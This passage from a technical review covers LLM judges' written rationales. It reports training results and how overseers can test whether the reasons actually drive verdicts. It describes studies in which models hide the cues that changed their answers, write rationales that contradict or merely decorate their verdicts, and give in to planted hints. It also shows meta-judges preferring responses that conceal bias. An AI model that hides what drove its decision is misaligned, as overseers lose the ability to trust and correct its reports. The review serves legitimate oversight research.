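where *O* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because λ is below 1, a correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one. The judge first learns to imitate the best judgments and then to prefer better judgments to worse ones. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs for this second stage come from cases where every sampled verdict was correct, so only the quality of the reasons separates them.

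The next table compares outcome-only training with training that also used reasons. The two projects may have scored JudgeBench differently, so only scores in the same row can be reliably compared.

| Project | Judge | RM-Bench, accuracy (%) | JudgeBench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 83.6 → 86.7 | 70.0 → 79.1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 → 87.1 | 75.7 → 82.0 |
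| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 → 67.0 | 39.1 → 42.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 73.5 → 76.2 | 48.3 → 52.0 |

### Better reasons that the judge may not use

All of these rewards depend only on the text the judge wrote and the verdict it gave, not on the verdict it would have given after different text. The two invented judges in the notebooks example would therefore receive the same rewards, and the training would not make the second judge, which barely responded to an altered rationale, more like the first.

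When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Learning to write good reasons evidently doesn't teach a judge to follow them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the outcome reward discourages such contradictions, since good reasons usually favor the correct answer. But a judge can still make its rationale and verdict agree by reaching each separately.

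Training a judge on its reasons can also improve its verdicts, which suggests a closer connection between the two. Sun and colleagues supplemented outcome-only training with the pairs in which every verdict was correct and only the reasons differed. The share of RM-Bench comparisons that the judge got right in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. The judge may have written better rationales and followed them. Or practice at describing errors may have made it better at detecting them, which would improve its verdicts even without a written rationale. An experimenter could test this by removing the rationale from both versions of the judge and comparing them again. If the gap in accuracy stayed the same, the better verdicts wouldn't depend on the better text.

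Sun and colleagues did intervene before and after training, but they edited the answers being judged. In each of 1,000 pairs, they made small edits to one answer so that an important fact about it changed, then checked whether the rationale's assessment of that fact changed too. It did so in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after for the Llama judge, and in 87.2% and 93.4% for the Qwen judge. The share of cases in which rationales repeated claims that the edits had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen.

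This is good evidence about how the answers affect the written reasons. Whether the reasons affect the verdict remains untested, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rationales reflect how the judge decides. None of the four projects seems to have edited rationales before and after training and compared the verdicts.

### Rewarding dependence itself

Other projects reward a model when its answer changes with its reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested the methods below on an LLM judge.

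Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried the simplest version, in August 2026. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. It earned

R = 1 + 0.3 · dep

for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, where dep is 1 if cutting its reasoning short changes the decision. The bonus didn't measurably increase dependence, and decisions were no better than chance differences between training runs could explain. A control suggests why. Replacing the missing reasoning with filler of the same length changed even more decisions than cutting it, so the model was reacting largely to the disturbed format. It could earn the bonus by needing some text in that position, whatever the text said.

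Truncation rewards have had mixed results. Yu and colleagues added two measures to the outcome reward: their truncation measure and a check on whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved, with no loss of accuracy. When the *CRoS* project used the truncation measure as a reward on Gemma-3-4B, accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 34.2%, against 41.8% with outcome-only training. The reasoning was also much shorter, averaging 316 tokens instead of 1,890. A model can make its answer sensitive to truncation by writing very little reasoning.

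*CRoS*, published in October 2026, scrambles the order of the reasoning steps instead, so that no step loses its content. Its score is

F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(scrambled orders),

where ℓ is the average log-probability, per token, of the model's final answer. Correct answers with higher scores earn more. Accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%. When a planted hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 34.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% after outcome-only training. But the model also gave in to hints more often, with a rate of 0.218 instead of 0.139. A judge with the same tendencies would be more open about a misleading label and also easier to mislead.

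The score has two weaknesses as a measure of dependence. First, a frozen copy of the original model computes ℓ, so the reward reflects how that copy responds to the text. The model in training could still reach its answer without using the text. Second, order matters much less in a typical rationale than in a puzzle solution. A judge might list four separate faults in Answer A and base its verdict on all of them, yet score near zero because the list works just as well in any order.

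To select training examples, *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) replaces one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue, and measures how far the log-probability of its original answer falls. It then fine-tunes the model on continuations where the fall was large. After this training, the average fall for Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics was 1.33, compared with 0.58 for a version fine-tuned only on final answers. Replacing a step thus typically made the original answer 3.8 times less likely, instead of 1.8 times. The model also became more sensitive to truncation of its reasoning, although the training didn't target this.

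Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their error ranges suggest a significant loss for Mistral-7B. It scored 41% on the mathematics problems after this training and 50% without it. The method also seems risky for a judge, because it teaches the model to continue from an irrelevant statement when it would do better to notice the problem and recover.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In one version, the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt while the model's weights are being updated, so the model has to learn to answer from its reasoning. In tests on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, models showed signs of relying more on their reasoning, and shortcuts were easier to see in it. Applied to a judge, this method would stop the verdict tokens from attending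 to the two answers during each update. The verdict could still use information about the answers that the rationale never mentions, because the activations at the rationale's tokens contain it.

The closest work to training a judge to depend on its rationale is *VeriSpoof* (2026), which trains a detector to label speech recordings as genuine or fake. *VeriSpoof* notes that a detector can write accurate rationales but still decide from the audio and write a rationale to match. To discourage this, the training reverses the statement about which part of the recording is synthetic in 20% of the examples with rationales, and trains only the decision that follows in those examples. The tests include kinds of edits not used in training, and check whether the decision stays the same when an irrelevant statement is changed. But a statement like "no synthesized segment" nearly gives the verdict, so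 a detector could pass by copying the conclusion from its rationale, much as a judge might copy "so B is better".

### A test before and after outcome-only training

One project gave a judge a false rationale both before and after training, although the training rewarded only verdicts. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two next steps for an AI agent, such as which link to click on a shopping site. One step came from an expert's demonstration and the other from the untrained model. During training, the model reasoned freely and earned its main reward for picking the expert's step.

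The model followed an inserted rationale for the wrong step 81.75% of the time before training and 28.25% of the time afterwards. In a separate test, removing the rationale lowered accuracy from 86.50% to 80.75%, so the model could usually choose correctly without one.

By the definition used here, the verdict came to depend much less on false text. Outcome-only training would produce this result if it raised p(v* | x, r) for bad rationales as well as good ones. The same result would appear if the judge were discounting bad arguments, as a careful judge should. Distinguishing these explanations would require the comparison suggested earlier, between false claims the judge can check and ones it can't.

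## What an overseer can learn from a rationale

An overseer is a person or model that decides how much to rely on an AI judge. Overseers read rationales to check whether a verdict is right, to find out why the judge gave it, or to detect bias across many verdicts. A rationale needs different properties for each purpose.

| Purpose | What the rationale needs | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a verdict | Soundness and agreement | Dependence and completeness |
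| Explaining a verdict | Completeness | Soundness and agreement |
| Detecting hidden bias | Completeness, above all where the bias changed the verdict | Soundness, agreement and dependence |

A rationale that points to a checkable error is useful even if it did not cause the score. In the notebooks example, a reader who sees "a quarter of 48 is 12" can confirm in seconds that Answer A is wrong, whatever made the judge choose B. The reader still has to check B, which could contain a worse mistake.

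Even a false statement can help explain a verdict. If the judge misread A's arithmetic and marked A down for an error that isn't there, the false criticism is the real reason, and the overseer needs to see it. Dependence also matters if the overseer wants to know whether the rationale helped produce the verdict or only described it. The overseer can't tell this by reading the rationale, since the two invented judges wrote identical words.

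### People checking verdicts

The closest study to this situation is *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They built an AI judge to fact-check sentences written by Gemini. For each sentence, the judge searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and labeled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. They focused on 280 sentences on which repeated runs of the judge often disagreed. The judge was right on 60.5% of these, and people working alone were right on about 69%.

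Different groups then saw different parts of the judge's output. Seeing only the search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy to 73.3%. They did better than unaided people when the judge was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 84% to 86% when the judge was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

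Even the benefit of the evidence didn't last as the raters gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, showing them the evidence made no measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. High-school graduates saw problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam and DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. The table gives the percentage of answers each group accepted.

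| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. For the full trace, then, the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each figure comes from about 100 judgments, so a gap of 7 points could be chance. Jain and colleagues showed people two opposed versions of their judge's output, which neither helped nor hurt.

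Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. With a model's explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the prediction. This may be because an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, whereas the engineering problems required physics and mathematics that most participants lacked. But access to the source isn't always enough. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who had a model's explanation relied on the AI's answers more than people who had only the source document, and missed errors as a result.

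### Models checking reasoning

A meta-judge is cheaper than a person but raises many false alarms. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. Three models then read the whole solution and either named the faulty step or reported that there was none. The figures are percentages.

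| Model | Reported an error in altered solutions | Named the right step | Reported an error in intact solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The high rates in the first column partly reflect a tendency to report errors even in rationales that have none. If one rationale in ten contained a faulty step, then at o4-mini's rates, about four in five of its reports would be false alarms.

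The models did better when asked only whether one given step followed from the steps before it. Here o4-mini caught 92.0% of the altered steps and rejected 10.4% of the intact ones. An overseer would therefore do well to ask a meta-judge about one claim at a time.

Gaps were harder to detect than errors. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from solutions, the models still gave them average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it was also shown what was missing. These models date from 2025, had no special training for the task (unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier), and scored mathematics, not judges' rationales. But an overseer who wants a meta-judge to detect what a rationale leaves out should test that ability first.

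### Finding out why

People's sense that they understand a model's answer is a poor guide to how the model reached it. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full traces. DeepSeek-R1 produced the traces in the process of answering, but a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterward.

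Language models also have trouble telling which parts of a text mattered. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared models' guesses with a direct measurement. They split a model's reasoning into steps, let the model continue 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

p(original answer | text including the step) − p(original answer | text before the step).

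One geometry solution contains two sentences that look almost equally important on the page. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign there, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test clearly shifted the probability by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues scored readers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a reader ranks these few important steps above the rest. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, repeating them scores only about 0.5 to 0.6, which serves as a ceiling. Qwen3.6-27B, the best reader not trained for the task, scored one-ninth of that ceiling. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to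 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with right answers.

This measure gives a step a score of zero if the model would write an equivalent step every time it continued from that point, even if the answer depends on it. The experiment also used small Qwen models on mathematics, not on judging. Still, it gives little reason to think that an overseer could identify the sentence that changed the verdict by reading a judge's rationale. Resampling from each sentence, or editing it, would be more reliable.

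### Looking for hidden bias

A rationale that doesn't mention a cue is weak evidence that the cue had no effect, as the low rates at which some judges acknowledge cues suggest. Suppose a label decides 20% of a judge's verdicts, and the judge mentions the label in 10% of those cases and never in the others. If a rationale doesn't mention the label, the chance that the label decided the verdict falls only from 20% to about 18%.

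How often a rationale is found to mention an influence also depends on the detection method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three automatic methods to decide whether 10,276 reasoning traces acknowledged a hint. All the traces came from models that had switched to the hinted answer. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of language models raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the trace treated the hint as a reason or only mentioned it in passing, gave 69.7%. For hints that tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. An overseer who reports that a judge admits a bias therefore has to define what counts as admitting it.

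Overseers may also discourage the admissions they are looking for. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected pairs of responses in which a model gave the same cue-driven answer, once admitting the cue's influence and once hiding it. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a reward model and rate each response from 0 to 10 for following instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the influence in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model that wrote them. Some prompts had told the model not to let the cue bias it, so admitting the influence also meant admitting disobedience, but the preference remained for cues without such an instruction. GPT-4o had not been trained as a reward model, but if a meta-judge used in training had the same preference, judges could learn to leave these admissions out of their rationales.

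### Questions with checkable answers

A meta-judge's ratings can depend heavily on the question it is asked. In the November 2026 study of denied requests, Arunkumar V had three models rate 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on two criteria, whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts they named would reverse the decision. The exact rules showed which explanations met the second criterion.

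The table gives the AUROC of each rating. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that works gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

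A low score in the middle column is partly expected, because a true reason may not be enough to reverse a denial. But the truth ratings were also a poor guide to which explanations named a rule behind the denial (0.54 to 0.56). The models gave 84% to 89% of all explanations a 4 or 5.

An overseer could ask an AI judge the parallel question: if someone corrected the faults named in this rationale and nothing else, would the verdict change? The overseer can check a sample of the replies by making the corrections and running the judge again. This check is essential because Qwen3.8-27B did poorly even on the better question, and these denials followed exact rules, unlike a judge's verdict.

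Planted errors also let reviewers check whether a rationale identifies the actual flaw. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write flawed answers that each contained one known kind of error. Judges chose between a flawed answer and a correct one and gave a brief reason. Another model then checked whether the rationales behind correct verdicts identified the relevant error. On a subset of cases that at least one judge got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales did so 83.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.4%. These cases were difficult, so the rates are probably higher on ordinary pairs.

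The same test can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in an average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the difficult pairs, 89.7%, but chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was a missing qualification.

### An audit in order

An overseer can combine these tests into an audit. The first step should be to have the judge write its reasons before its verdict, because changing the output order later could alter the verdicts and make earlier results useless. The overseer should also record which verdict the software reads. This takes almost no extra work if the judge already writes a rationale, although the overseer has to measure accuracy again. This step has a major limitation, since reasons that come first may still have no effect on the verdict.

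The next step is to swap cues, such as the order of the answers and labels like those Tapwal and colleagues used. Each cue takes two runs per pair, so three cues on 500 pairs take 3,000 runs, plus repeats to measure chance variation. Cue swaps work on any judge, but they reveal only the effects of the cues tested and don't show whether a cue affected the score through the rationale.

After that, the overseer can edit the reasons. The full design described earlier takes 20 runs per pair, although most generate only a verdict, and it usually needs an open-weight judge. It doesn't detect cases where the judge corrects an edited reason without saying so.

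The overseer can next check the evidence that the rationale cites. A simple program can confirm at almost no cost that each quotation appears in the answer or the source, but a person or a model still has to check that it supports the claim. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of models' reasoning about persuasive images, estimates that checking a rationale costs $0.60 with three people spending a minute each and $0.017 with GPT-6 Astra. People accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that the model accepted, and most disagreements were over rationales that only the model rejected. An overseer who finds similar results could have people review mainly the rationales that the model rejects. Checking the cited evidence can't reveal evidence that the judge left out, and even genuine evidence may not have affected the verdict.

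The last step is to have people independently grade a sample of the judged answers without seeing the judge's scores or rationales. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis by AI agents, did this for 450 verdicts, half of them passes and half fails. The human graders disagreed with 31 verdicts, and in 22 of those the judge had passed a wrong answer. So about 10% of the passes were wrong, compared with 4% of the fails. To estimate a judge's overall error rate from such a sample, the overseer has to weight the two error rates by how often the judge passes and fails answers.

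Hiding the judge's output protects against what *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the "rubber-stamp effect", in which tired reviewers passively agree with a model's label. The paper also suggests planting wrong labels to test whether reviewers are paying attention, which would help whenever they can see the judge's label. The choice of reviewers may also matter, since people with a more favorable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors in *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

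Independent grading is usually the most expensive step. At $0.60 each, 450 verdicts would cost $270, and a long answer takes far more than three minutes to grade. Independent grading shows how often the judge is wrong but not why, and it can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in one verdict in 1,000, a random sample of 450 has a 64% chance of missing it. People and the judge may also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and then their grades will agree because of that bias.

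### The case for collecting rationales

A rationale can make a judge's verdict much faster to check, although collecting only verdicts is cheaper and sometimes no less accurate. If the judge writes that a quarter of 48 is 12, a reviewer can start by checking that calculation. A reviewer who sees only the letter B has to search both answers for the mistake.

Suspicious rationales are also more informative than reassuring ones. RRM-32B's users could have taken its shallow reasons as a warning before they trained a model on its verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's lenient grading of "major" errors was easy to diagnose because the model had listed its deductions. And if a judge mentions an answer's author, the overseer can next swap the stated author and see whether the score changes.

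Reviewers can grade a sample without the rationales and open them only where their grade differs from the judge's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. A reviewer who has accepted Answer A can then read in the rationale that it takes $14 off instead of $12, redo the sum, and change the grade.
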